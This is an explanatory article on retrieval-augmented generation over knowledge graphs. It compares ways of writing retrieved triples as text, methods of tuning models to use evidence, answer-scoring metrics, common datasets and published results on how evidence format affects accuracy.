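# Retrieval-augmented generation: how the form of retrieved evidence affects language models, and how models are tuned to use it

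## What happens between retrieving a fact and answering from it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches an outside store, such as a collection of documents or a database, for evidence about a question and copies what it finds into a language model's prompt. The model then answers using both the question and the evidence. Igbekele and Daramola (2026), in *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques*, call the two parts a retriever and a generator. They also give the usual reason for using RAG, which is that it gives the model access to up-to-date knowledge without retraining.

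The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). They combined a generator of 400 million parameters with a searchable index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, the system gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time. A model with 11 billion parameters and no index did so 34.5% of the time. It had only its parametric knowledge, meaning what a model can recall from its weights when the prompt holds no evidence.

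Wikipedia passages are already prose, so they can go into a prompt unchanged, but software has to write out the contents of tables and knowledge graphs as text first. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things. Each fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), and there are many ways to write one as text.

### One question from start to finish

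*Graph-based Approaches and Functionalities in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into four steps: the user's query, retrieval, prompting and the output. An example of a query is "Marie Curie's birthplace is the capital of which country?"

Retrieval from a graph usually begins with entity linking, in which software matches names in the question to entries in the graph. Here it finds Marie Curie. It then follows links outwards, and each link it follows is a hop. The answer lies two hops away, because one link leads from Marie Curie to Warsaw and a second from Warsaw to Poland. Suppose that the search returns four triples:

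- (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw)
- (Warsaw, capital of, Poland)
- (Marie Curie, worked in, Paris)
- (Paris, capital of, France)

This set of triples is the subgraph for the question. The first two form the answer path, the triples that lead from the question to its answer. The two about Paris are distractors, and they are rather misleading because they form a path of the same shape that ends at the wrong country. Real subgraphs are much larger. *KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) used 200 triples per question to test how models read graphs.

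To retrieve from documents, Lewis and colleagues used one neural network to turn each passage z into a vector d(z) and another to turn the question x into a vector q(x). They ranked passages by the inner product of the two vectors, so that p(z|x) is proportional to exp(d(z)·q(x)). This method scores each passage independently of the others, so a passage about Warsaw that never mentions Marie Curie may rank low for a question about her, even when the answer depends on it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Graphs (GraphRAG)* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for drugs that treat epithelioid sarcoma, a cancer, and also act on the product of the gene EZH2. Graph software can collect the drugs linked to the disease and those linked to the gene, then keep the drugs that appear in both lists, whereas a search by similarity of wording ignores those links.

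The next step is verbalisation, which means turning the retrieved structure into text for the prompt. This is necessary because a language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas a graph has no order. Nothing in the subgraph above puts the birth in Warsaw before the job in Paris, so the triples have to be put in some order. Even with the wording fixed and one triple to a line, four triples can be arranged in 4! = 24 orders, and ten in more than 3.6 million.

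The wording is a choice too. According to Markowitz and colleagues, the most common practice is a plain list of triples, and designers tend to assume that any other format would do as well. Zhu and colleagues instead describe a system that rewrites triples as a sentence. For the running example that might give "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, which is the capital of Poland." The sentence contains the same two facts as the list, but it has already joined them, whereas the list mentions Warsaw on two separate lines and leaves the joining to the model. (Other notations, such as JSON and Turtle, come up in the next section.)

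Software then puts the text into a prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds the evidence and the question. Filled in, a simple template might look like this:

```
Answer the question using only the facts below.

Marie Curie | born in | Warsaw
Warsaw | capital of | Poland
Marie Curie | worked in | Paris
Paris | capital of | France

Question: Marie Curie's birthplace is the capital of which country?
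```

The opening line is a grounding instruction, which tells the model to answer only from the supplied facts. From this prompt the model generates its answer one token at a time. The whole step fits into one line:

y = model(template, f(G), q)

Here G is the subgraph, f is the verbalisation method, q is the question and y is the answer. The notation follows Markowitz and colleagues, except that the template is a separate item because experimenters vary it too.

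The central question is how changing f affects y when G stays the same. To answer it, an experimenter must hold the model, the template and the question fixed along with the subgraph. If a new system retrieves different triples and also writes them differently, either change could explain a better score, so we learn little about format from the comparison.

A correct answer also does not prove that the model used the retrieved evidence. Most language models can probably name the country whose capital is Warsaw without any help. Lewis and colleagues found that when no retrieved passage contained the right answer to a Natural Questions item, their system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages and some from facts stored in the model's weights. The figure is old and the model was small, but the problem remains because larger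 models store more facts.

### Ways to adapt a model to its evidence

If a model answers "France" to the question above, a developer can try to correct it in several ways. The easiest is to change the prompt, for instance by adding a firmer instruction or a few solved examples. This requires no training and leaves the model unchanged.

Prompt tuning replaces hand-written words with learned numbers. A language model first turns every token into a vector, called its embedding. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a few extra vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the embedded text. They trained only the soft prompt, on examples with known answers, and kept the model frozen, meaning its weights did not change. For their largest model, which has 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trainable numbers.

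An ordinary soft prompt is the same for every question in a task, so it can carry general guidance but not evidence for a particular question, such as one about Marie Curie. Graph tokens are soft-prompt vectors that can carry this evidence, because a graph neural network computes them anew from the things and links in each retrieved subgraph. Han and colleagues say the motive for such encoders is that pasting a complicated graph into a prompt as plain text may obscure its structure.

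Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Full fine-tuning may change all of them, and it leaves the developer with another complete copy of the model for each task. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, now a standard alternative that trains far fewer numbers. It keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA and training changes only B and A. For example, the attention layers of GPT-3 contain square matrices with 12,288 rows, or about 151 million numbers each. With B and A at rank two, which Hu and colleagues found could be enough, training adjusts 49,152 numbers per matrix instead of 151 million. After training, the developer can add BA into W₀, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

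The choice of training examples matters for RAG in either kind of fine-tuning. Robust fine-tuning pairs questions with bad evidence as well as good, in the hope that the model learns to ignore triples like the two about Paris.

Reinforcement learning also changes weights, but the developer supplies a score instead of an example answer to copy. The model produces its own attempts, a program rates them, and training makes the better-rated attempts more likely. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied this to models that search for themselves. Such a model can write a search query in the middle of its reasoning, whereas the ordinary pipeline retrieves once, before the model starts. The software pastes in the results, and the cycle repeats until the model gives an answer or runs out of turns. In the running example, a model could look up where Marie Curie was born, read "Warsaw",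 and then search for the country whose capital is Warsaw. Jin and colleagues left the pasted-in text out of the training calculation because the model did not write it and should not learn to imitate it.

Their reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the expected one. More recent methods keep this reward and add to it. *OASES* (2026), for example, also rewards each search according to how much the new information improves the model's ability to answer. Because answer scores can be used both to evaluate finished systems and to train them, it matters exactly what each score counts.

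### How the answers are scored

Exact match is the strictest of the usual scores. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) defines it as 1 if the model's answer is identical to any of the accepted (gold) answers after both are normalised, and 0 otherwise. Normalisation removes differences that should not count, such as capitalisation and punctuation.

Token F1 gives an answer partial credit for the words it shares with the gold answer. Its usual form comes from *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced a large set of reading comprehension questions on Wikipedia articles. Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the gold answer, and recall is the share of words in the gold answer that also occur in the model's answer. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a question has several gold answers, the highest F1 counts. A system's score is its average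 F1 over all questions.

Suppose that the gold answer to the running question is "Poland" and the model replies "the Republic of Poland". Both scores in *SQuAD* ignore articles, so "the" drops out and three words remain. Exact match is 0. One word in three is in the gold answer, which makes precision 1/3, and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.5. The same arithmetic for some other replies gives:

| Model's answer | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
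|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the Republic of Poland | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, the capital of Poland | 0 | 1/9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four replies are right, but only one gets full marks. People lose points in the same way. When *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against other people's, humans reached 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most of the mismatches came from inessential words that one person included and another omitted.

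Hit@1, often written Hits@1, comes from systems that return a ranked list of candidates, and is the share of questions for which the first candidate is correct. Researchers also use it for language models, which return text instead of a ranking. *KnowledgeNavigator* (2023), for example, used it to score answers that a language model generated from graph evidence. Whether "the Republic of Poland" counts as a hit then depends on the matching rule. A program that maps the reply to the graph's entry for Poland would accept it, but one that compares strings would not.

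Many questions to a knowledge graph have several correct answers, and some papers report an F1 that compares sets of answers rather than the words in them. This F1 is not comparable with token F1. If the gold set is {Poland} and a system returns {Poland, France}, precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and the set-based F1 is 0.67.

### The datasets that recur

Most experiments on graph evidence use questions from a few datasets. Several of these datasets include queries in SPARQL, a language for querying knowledge graphs, so anyone with the right version of the graph can recompute the answers.

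- WebQSP has 4,737 questions over Freebase, a general knowledge graph whose last version dates from August 2015. Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, built it with SPARQL queries written by trained annotators, and they scored it with the F1 over sets of answers. The questions need at most two hops, by the count in *UniKGQA* (2022).
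- ComplexWebQuestions has 34,689 harder questions, also over Freebase and with up to four hops. Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, extended WebQSP's queries by program and paid crowdworkers to reword the resulting questions in natural English.
- MetaQA has more than 400,000 questions about films, of one, two or three hops, which *Variational Reasoning for Question Answering with Knowledge Graph* (2017) introduced. Its standard version fills in text templates, and its graph is small, with 135,000 triples and only nine relations.
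- LC-QuAD 2.0 has 30,000 questions with paraphrases and SPARQL queries, and it works with both Wikidata and the 2018 version of DBpedia, two large public graphs drawn from or allied to Wikipedia.
- QALD is a series of public challenges. Earlier rounds centred on DBpedia, and the tenth moved to Wikidata with questions in English, German, Russian and Chinese, as its organisers announced in *10th Question Answering over Linked Data (QALD) Challenge @ ESWC 2022* (2022). Usbeck, Yan and colleagues, in *QALD-10*, note that researchers are gradually turning away from benchmarks on Freebase and DBpedia.
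- Natural Questions involves no graph. Systems answer its questions from Wikipedia text, usually under exact match, and it appears mostly in work on retrieved passages.

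## In what ways can a retrieved subgraph be written as text?

Most verbalisation methods apply fixed rules to the triples, and a program could usually rebuild the subgraph from the resulting text. A language model can write the text instead, which gives more natural English but is not guaranteed to include every fact. The four triples about Marie Curie, Warsaw and Paris show how the main forms differ.

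### The running example in different notations

Plain triples are the simplest form. In KG-LLM-Bench, Markowitz and colleagues put them in order of subject and then relation. Alphabetical sorting turns the example into this:

```
(Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw)
(Marie Curie, worked in, Paris)
(Paris, capital of, France)
(Warsaw, capital of, Poland)
```

The list keeps every fact and the direction of every link, but sorting has moved the two triples of the answer path to opposite ends. Relation names can also be hard to interpret outside a sentence. For example, (Irène Joliot-Curie, mother, Marie Curie) could be misread to mean that Irène was the mother rather than the daughter. Names are also less exact than the graph's own entries. A graph has separate entries for Paris in France and Paris in Texas, but both may appear in the list as "Paris".

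Template sentences solve the problem of direction. A person writes one pattern for each relation, such as "X was born in Y", and a program fills in the names:

```
Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. Warsaw is the capital of Poland.
Marie Curie worked in Paris. Paris is the capital of France.
```

Writing a sentence pattern for each relation is practical for MetaQA, which has nine. It takes a lot of work for the 627 Freebase relations that *Retrieve-Rewrite-Answer* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2023) kept for WebQSP. It is impractical for one of the graphs in *OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026), which language models extracted from economic and policy documents and which has 17,175 relations. Some developers skip the patterns and string the labels together. The "prose" format tested in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) does this, so its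 lines, such as "Sungkyunkwan University country South Korea," are triples without the punctuation.

Linked paths join triples that share a thing:

```
Marie Curie → born in → Warsaw → capital of → Poland
Marie Curie → worked in → Paris → capital of → France
```

Marie Curie and Poland are now on the same line. The method needs a starting point, usually the entity the question names, and it leaves out any triple that no path reaches. When paths branch, each one also repeats the part they share. If the subgraph included the river that runs through Warsaw, a third path would have to repeat "Marie Curie → born in → Warsaw".

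JSON is a common notation for exchanging data between programs. Developers often use it to group facts by subject:

```
{
  "Marie Curie": {"born in": ["Warsaw"], "worked in": ["Paris"]},
  "Warsaw": {"capital of": ["Poland"]},
  "Paris": {"capital of": ["France"]}
}
```

YAML can express the same grouping with indentation and dashes instead of brackets and quotation marks. Either way, all the links from Marie Curie are together and her name appears only once. Links to any one entity remain scattered, so finding everything that points to Poland means reading every entry.

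Turtle belongs to the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a family of web standards for publishing triples. It gives everything an identifier and attaches the readable names separately. In the style of KG-LLM-Bench, but without the opening lines that define the prefixes, the example looks like this:

```
ex:R1 rdfs:label "born in" .
ex:R2 rdfs:label "worked in" .
ex:R3 rdfs:label "capital of" .
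ex:1 rdfs:label "Marie Curie" ; ex:R1 ex:2 ; ex:R2 ex:3 .
ex:2 rdfs:label "Warsaw" ; ex:R3 ex:4 .
ex:3 rdfs:label "Paris" ; ex:R3 ex:5 .
ex:4 rdfs:label "Poland" .
ex:5 rdfs:label "France" .
```

Identifiers distinguish the two Parises. Markowitz and colleagues also gave each entity a type, such as country or language. With identifiers, however, no line links Warsaw to Poland by name, so a model has to work out that ex:2 is Warsaw, ex:R3 means "capital of" and ex:4 is Poland.

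JSON-LD, a version of JSON for linked data, contains the same identifiers with more punctuation:

```
{"@graph": [
  {"@id": "ex:R1", "label": "born in"},
  {"@id": "ex:R2", "label": "worked in"},
  {"@id": "ex:R3", "label": "capital of"},
  {"@id": "ex:1", "label": "Marie Curie",
   "ex:R1": [{"@id": "ex:2"}], "ex:R2": [{"@id": "ex:3"}]},
  {"@id": "ex:2", "label": "Warsaw", "ex:R3": [{"@id": "ex:4"}]},
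  {"@id": "ex:3", "label": "Paris", "ex:R3": [{"@id": "ex:5"}]},
  {"@id": "ex:4", "label": "Poland"},
  {"@id": "ex:5", "label": "France"}
]}
```

Experimenters who use JSON-LD can still produce quite different text. Canedo's version puts each object's name next to its identifier, so the model doesn't have to look the name up elsewhere, but it gives relations only as Wikidata codes, such as P17 for "country". The prompt doesn't define these codes, so the model has to know them already.

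Finally, a language model asked to describe the subgraph might write:

```
Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, the capital of Poland, and later
worked in Paris, the capital of France.
```

This version is the easiest to read, and it connects both paths. But it adds the word "later", which is true but not supported by the four triples. They don't give the order of events, so the model must have taken it from parametric knowledge or guessed.

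### Names, structure and syntax

These versions differ in several ways at once. In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2026) separate these differences by dividing a serialisation into node labelling, computational structure and syntax. They devised the scheme for graphs whose nodes have only numbers, where a typical task is finding the shortest path between two nodes, but it can be adapted to knowledge graphs.

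Node labelling is the choice of what to call each thing. In a numbered graph the choice is arbitrary, and Herbst and colleagues point out that renumbering leaves the amount of work the same. In a knowledge graph, names carry meaning. If "Warsaw" becomes "ex:2" and its label is missing, the model can no longer connect the triple with anything it has learned about the city. Relations have names too, so this part of the scheme must include them. Canedo's use of P17 for "country" changes the name, although the notation changes as well.

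Computational structure covers how the text organises and orders the links. An edge list has one entry per link. An adjacency list groups the links by node, as the JSON above does for outgoing links. An adjacency matrix has a row and a column for every node, so the running example would need 25 cells to record four links among five nodes. Herbst and colleagues expect structure to cause lasting differences in performance because it changes how much searching a task requires. Finding every neighbour of a node in a shuffled edge list means reading the whole list, whereas an adjacency list has them in one place.

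Syntax is the surface notation. Any preference a model has here would come from its training, for example from having seen a lot of code. The three parts apply to the versions above as follows:

| Form | Names | Structure | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain triples | Readable | Edge list | Brackets and commas |
| Template sentences | Readable | Edge list | English |
| Linked paths | Readable | Paths from a starting point | Arrows |
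| Grouped JSON | Readable | Grouped by subject | JSON |
| Grouped YAML | Readable | Grouped by subject | YAML |
| Turtle | Identifiers, with separate labels | Grouped by subject | Turtle |
| JSON-LD | Identifiers, with separate labels | Grouped by subject | JSON |
| Free prose | Readable, perhaps reworded | Up to the model | English |

Grouped JSON and YAML differ only in syntax, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of syntax. Plain triples and JSON-LD differ in all three respects, so if a model does worse with JSON-LD, any of the three could be the reason. "JSON" can also refer to different layouts. Herbst and colleagues wrote an edge list in JSON to vary only the syntax, while Markowitz and colleagues used JSON grouped by subject.

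Canedo notes that Turtle, JSON-LD and RDF/XML (an older RDF notation) regroup triples by subject, which partly undoes whatever order the experimenter has chosen. The prompt template may also have to change with the format. Each template in KG-LLM-Bench includes a sentence describing the notation to the model, but in the printed examples the descriptions for the plain list and JSON are swapped. This may be only a mistake in the appendix, but if the experiments used the same prompts, the comparison between the two formats is less reliable than it looks.

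### What each form costs in tokens

Markowitz and colleagues measured the average length of their prompts with 200 triples, and Canedo measured the average length of subgraphs with 50. Dividing by the number of triples makes the two sets of figures roughly comparable:

| Format | Markowitz and colleagues, 200 triples | Tokens per triple | Canedo, 50 triples | Tokens per triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
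| Plain triples | 2,645 | 13 | – | – |
| Labels strung together | – | – | 644 | 13 |
| Grouped YAML | 2,903 | 15 | – | – |
| Grouped JSON | 4,505 | 23 | – | – |
| RDF/XML | – | – | 1,508 | 30 |
| Turtle | 8,171 | 41 | – | – |
| N-Triples | – | – | 2,383 | 48 |
| JSON-LD | 13,503 | 68 | 1,642 | 33 |

JSON takes 55% more tokens than YAML for the same facts in the same groups, entirely because of punctuation and spacing. N-Triples, another RDF notation, is long because it includes the full web address of every entity and relation. Canedo's version also repeats each fact in readable names on a comment line. The two figures for JSON-LD differ by a factor of two, probably because the two versions treat names so differently. Markowitz and colleagues had already trimmed their version, and they warn that a naive encoding could be much longer.

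These differences in length matter when the prompt has limited space. At the rates in KG-LLM-Bench, 3,000 tokens would hold about 225 plain triples but only about 44 in JSON-LD, so a developer who picks JSON-LD may have to leave out facts that would fit in a plain list. Longer text does not necessarily mean worse answers, though, and N-Triples was among the more accurate formats in Canedo's experiments.

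### Training a model to rewrite triples

Graph-to-text models are language models trained to turn structured data into sentences. Wu and colleagues tried two ready-made ones, MVP and MTL, on MetaQA's two-hop questions, and gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) the resulting text to answer from. They measured Hit@1, which they defined as the share of replies containing at least one correct answer. ChatGPT scored 93.2% with plain triples, 92.9% with MVP's sentences and 80.7% with MTL's. Wu and colleagues attributed MTL's lower score to meaning lost in the conversion.

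They then trained their own rewriter. No dataset paired question-answering subgraphs with good descriptions, so they had to build one:

1. For each training question, software retrieved the correct subgraph and wrote it as plain triples.
2. ChatGPT turned the triples into sentences.
3. ChatGPT answered the question from those sentences. If the reply contained a correct answer, the triples and the sentences went into the training set as a pair. If not, the pair was thrown away.
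4. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 and Flan-T5 models on the surviving pairs, using LoRA. They had more than 12,000 pairs for WebQSP and more than 13,000 for MetaQA.

For each new question, a retriever predicts how many hops it needs and which relations to follow, then collects up to five paths. The rewriter describes each path, and software joins the descriptions into a paragraph for the answering model.

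Wu and colleagues call the rewriter "answer-sensitive", but its prompt contains only the triples, not the question. Answers influence the rewriter only through the filter in step 3. A bad description could easily pass that filter if ChatGPT could already answer the question without the description, and ChatGPT answered 60.6% of the MetaQA test questions with no evidence.

The table gives Hit@1 for plain triples and for text from the rewriter based on Llama-2 7B. ZJQA is a Chinese dataset, mostly about robotics, and Wu and colleagues used Chinese versions of the Llama models for it.

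| Answering model | MetaQA, triples | MetaQA, rewritten | ZJQA, triples | ZJQA, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 97.0 | 97.7 | 88.7 | 93.1 |
| Llama-2 13B | 96.8 | 98.9 | 84.5 | 93.2 |
| ChatGPT | 93.2 | 97.7 | 92.0 | 92.9 |

Rewriting the retrieved facts improved results in every case, by 0.8 to 8.7 percentage points. With the larger 13B rewriter and Llama-2 13B answering, 459 of 14,872 MetaQA questions went from wrong to right, but 119 went from right to wrong. Both versions used the same retrieved facts, but the rewriter worked path by path, while the plain version removed duplicate triples and listed the rest, so the structure may have changed along with the wording.

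Wu and colleagues report far larger gains over earlier systems. On WebQSP, the 11-billion-parameter T5 model scored 79.4% with their method and 24.9% with KAPING, which supplies plain triples. But KAPING also chooses its triples differently, by their similarity to the question, so most of that gap could be due to retrieval. The KAPING score also comes from the KAPING paper.

A description that ignores the question may give Paris as much space as Warsaw. Question-focused rewriting tries to avoid this. *CoTKR* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has the rewriter alternate between a step of reasoning and the knowledge needed for that step. In the running example, the rewriter might first identify Marie Curie's birthplace as the fact needed and write that she was born in Warsaw, then identify the country whose capital is Warsaw as the next fact needed and write that this is Poland, without mentioning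 Paris. A further stage of training adjusts the rewriter using feedback from the answering model. With this approach, the rewriter comes close to answering the question itself, and if it picks the wrong path, the answering model may never receive the right one.

### Rewriting with a prompt alone

A capable model can rewrite triples as text without any special training. In *Walk&Retrieve*, Böckling, Paulheim and Iana do this before anyone asks a question. They follow links outwards from each entity in the graph to make walks, which are up to four links long on MetaQA. They choose the links either at random or by breadth-first search, which visits the nearest entities first and never visits the same one twice. They then prompt a language model to turn each walk into a sentence, telling it that the triples are in a logical order and that it should return only the sentence.

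The sentences go into an index. When a question arrives, the software finds the three most similar entities in the graph and the three most relevant walks for each, and the model answers from those in a single call. If a fact changes, only the walks that contain it need rewriting. However, many sentences must be written before any question can be answered. Breadth-first search produced about nine distinct walks per entity, which would mean roughly 400,000 sentences for MetaQA's 43,000 entities.

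With Llama 3.1 70B, the breadth-first version of *Walk&Retrieve* reached 68.0% Hit@1, averaged over MetaQA's one-, two- and three-hop questions. SubgraphRAG, which supplies plain triples, reached 43.9%, but the two systems also retrieve different facts. The random-walk version of *Walk&Retrieve* used the same rewriting prompt as the breadth-first version and reached only 55.6%, so changing which facts reached the model made a 12-point difference by itself.

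Böckling and colleagues also ran *Retrieve-Rewrite-Answer*, and it scored 47.5%, far below the 97% or more that its developers had reported for two-hop questions. Differences in setup may explain some of the gap. Böckling and colleagues averaged over all three depths and used a different answering model, which they allowed to reply that it did not know. The original experiment also gave the retriever the true number of hops for each MetaQA question. Still, the gap is large enough that the original scores are a poor guide to how the system would perform elsewhere.

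### When rewriting changes the facts

Ieng and colleagues measured how often a model alters the content of a triple when rewriting it as a sentence. Their system proposes triples that may be missing from a knowledge graph and asks a language model, Mistral-7B, whether each one is valid. In one variant, a model first turns the proposed triple into a sentence. They tested two prompts for this step on 500 candidate triples from CoDEx-M, a dataset drawn from Wikidata.

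The simple prompt only instructed the model to write the triple as a sentence. The model did this faithfully for 462 of the 500 triples and changed the meaning of the other 38, or about 8%. It tended to turn false triples into plausible statements. Given (Warsaw, capital of, France), it might write that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. The explicit prompt instructed the model to transform the triple "no matter if it is valid or not" and to avoid negative constructions. All 500 of the resulting sentences were faithful, though with a sample of this size the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

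The candidates in this test were machine-generated guesses, many of them false, so a rewriter would probably make fewer such changes to facts retrieved from a good knowledge graph. But the risk is greatest where a fact conflicts with what the rewriter learned in training. If a country moves its capital, a rewriter with old training data might replace the new capital with the old one before the answering model sees it.

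Wu and colleagues checked the final answer when they built their training set, but this check would miss a changed fact that the question did not depend on. A program could check that every name in the triples appears in the sentence. That would catch the switch from France to Poland, but it would accept "Warsaw is not the capital of France" because the names still match.

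## How much does the format of graph evidence change the answers?

Published estimates range from almost no effect to differences of more than 60%. One reason for the wide range is that few experimenters changed only the notation. Most also changed the names, the order or even the facts, and they tested very different models on very different tasks.

### Triples against prose, 2023 and 2024

Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, ran an early test while developing KAPING, the system that picks triples by their similarity to the question. KAPING normally puts ten plain triples in the prompt. For comparison, they tried sentences from a verbaliser, a model that other researchers had trained to turn triples into prose. They used 1,466 questions from WebQSP with facts from Wikidata, and counted a reply as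 correct if it contained the name of any gold answer. The table gives the percentage correct:

| Model | No evidence | Plain triples | Verbaliser's sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 3 billion weights | 18.4 | 40.4 | 43.3 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 33.8 | 53.3 | 53.0 |
| T0, 3 billion | 24.6 | 49.9 | 47.8 |
| T0, 11 billion | 44.2 | 58.7 | 53.2 |

Triples and sentences each improved the score by 9 to 25 points, while the choice between them made a difference of at most 5.5. T0 did better with triples and T5 with sentences. Baek and colleagues suggest this is because T0 is a version of T5 trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, which is plausible, but they ran each model only once. Retrieval was also slightly worse with sentences. The top-ranked fact contained the answer for 31.1% of questions when the retriever compared sentences, and for 33.4% when it compared triples. If the retriever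 also used the sentences to choose the ten facts in the prompt, some of T0's loss came from retrieval.

In *Talk like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) used synthetic graphs, which contain no real facts. They asked models basic questions about structure, such as whether two nodes are connected, and varied how the text named the nodes and described the links. One version presented the nodes as people and the links as friendships. According to Canedo, the choice among nine such encodings changed accuracy by 4.8% to 61.8% on five versions of Google's PaLM model.

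These are the largest differences in the literature, but we can't infer much from them about factual questions. In a structural task, an encoding that lists each node's neighbours together can save the model a lot of searching. A question about where someone was born usually needs only one triple, so the format can save less searching.

Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, found that for questions about real facts, a randomly shuffled list of triples worked better than fluent text. They took 2,000 questions each from LC-QuAD 2.0 and KQAPro, another set of questions over Wikidata, and 64 from an early round of QALD. For each question they extracted the answer path, added random neighbouring facts, and wrote all of these facts in four ways: shuffled triples, linked paths, sentences from fixed rules, and text from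 the graph-to-text model MVP. ChatGPT and two sizes of Vicuna, an open model, answered from each version. Exact match was highest with shuffled triples and tended to fall as the text became more fluent.

An obvious objection is that MVP may have garbled the facts. Dai and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with text written by people. DocRED is a set of Wikipedia passages whose facts human annotators have marked as triples, and ChemDisGene does the same for abstracts of biomedical papers. The experimenters built questions from chains of these triples, using templates, and had ChatGPT reword them. Each model then received either the original document or its triples in random order. GPT-4 gave these percentages of exact matches:

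| Hops | DocRED, document | DocRED, triples | ChemDisGene, document | ChemDisGene, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2 | 75.5 | 46.7 | 60.9 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 23.0 | 10.5 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 17.7 | 25.3 | 8.1 | 19.7 |

The other four models also did better with triples on both datasets and at every depth, so the direction of the result is clear. However, the triples and documents differed in content as well as form. The questions came from the same triples that the models received, so the list contained the facts needed to answer them, in nearly the same words, and little else. A document has other content, refers to people as "he" or "she", and may express a relation indirectly, so a model reading it has to work out facts that the annotators had already extracted. Exact-match scoring may widen the gap, because the gold answers are names from the triples and the document may use a variant of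 the name.

The low scores on longer questions are also strange. GPT-4 answered only 23.0% of the two-hop DocRED questions correctly, even though its small set of triples included the whole answer path. The weaker ChatGPT had answered 93.2% of the two-hop questions in MetaQA, although under more lenient scoring. The wording of Dai's questions or the strictness of the scoring probably lowered the scores. So the experiment supports giving a model extracted facts instead of a long document, if reliable facts are available. It doesn't show that rewriting the same triples as short, faithful sentences would do any harm.

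### Lookup, counting and path-finding

KG-LLM-Bench compared five structured notations and no prose. Markowitz and colleagues drew subgraphs of 200 triples from a part of Wikidata about countries and wrote each one as a list of triples, grouped JSON, grouped YAML, Turtle and JSON-LD. Seven models from 2024 answered 100 questions on each of five tasks, scored by exact match. The researchers then repeated everything with invented country names to see whether the models were relying on memory. The overall average was 38.5% with real names and 38.3% with invented ones, so memory seems to have mattered little.

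The averages over the seven models, with real names, were:

| Task | List of triples | JSON | YAML | Turtle | JSON-LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a triple is in the graph | 92.7 | 90.7 | 89.7 | 79.1 | 78.6 |
| Count an entity's links of one type | 43.6 | 48.1 | 45.7 | 36.4 | 37.6 |
| Count an entity's neighbours that have some property | 49.9 | 52.9 | 51.1 | 35.6 | 32.3 |
| Find the entity with the most links | 14.4 | 12.3 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 12.0 |
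| Find the shortest path between two entities | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| All tasks | 41.2 | 41.9 | 40.6 | 34.9 | 34.2 |

Grouped JSON had its clearest advantage over the list on the two counting tasks. Suppose that the question is how many countries South Korea has diplomatic relations with. In JSON, the relevant part of the evidence might look like this:

```
"South Korea": {
  "diplomatic relation": ["Ukraine", "Colombia"],
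  "member of": ["G20"]
}
```

To count South Korea's diplomatic relations in the bracketed format, the model has to find "South Korea", then "diplomatic relation", and count the items in the brackets. In a list of triples, it has to pick out every line with both the right subject and the right relation. The bracketed format had a modest advantage of 4.5 points for counting one entity's links with real names and 2.7 with invented ones. The advantage may have been small because Markowitz and colleagues sorted the triples by subject and relation, which put the relevant lines next to each other. A shuffled list would probably have done worse, but they didn't test one.

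Grouping by subject helps much less with links that point to an entity, because these stay scattered under different headings. When the task was to find the entity with the most links, models did better with outgoing links than with incoming ones in every format. The plain list did slightly better overall than the other formats on this task. Markowitz and colleagues point out that an entity's name appears in the list once for each of its links, so the entity with the most links is also the one named most often. In grouped JSON, a country with forty outgoing links may appear as a heading only once.

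However, the format didn't make models good at counting. They were right more than 80% of the time when the count was one, and more than half the time for counts up to four. For higher counts, accuracy soon fell to around 10%.

The results also depend on the model. Averaging the published scores for real and invented names gives:

| Model | List of triples | JSON | YAML | Turtle | JSON-LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
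| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.2 | 48.7 | 48.0 | 51.5 | 47.1 |
| Nova Pro | 45.6 | 45.4 | 44.7 | 45.6 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.6 | 46.8 | 44.1 | 32.4 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.9 | 44.4 | 44.7 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Nova Lite | 41.6 | 42.3 | 40.4 | 33.9 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.2 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 36.2 |
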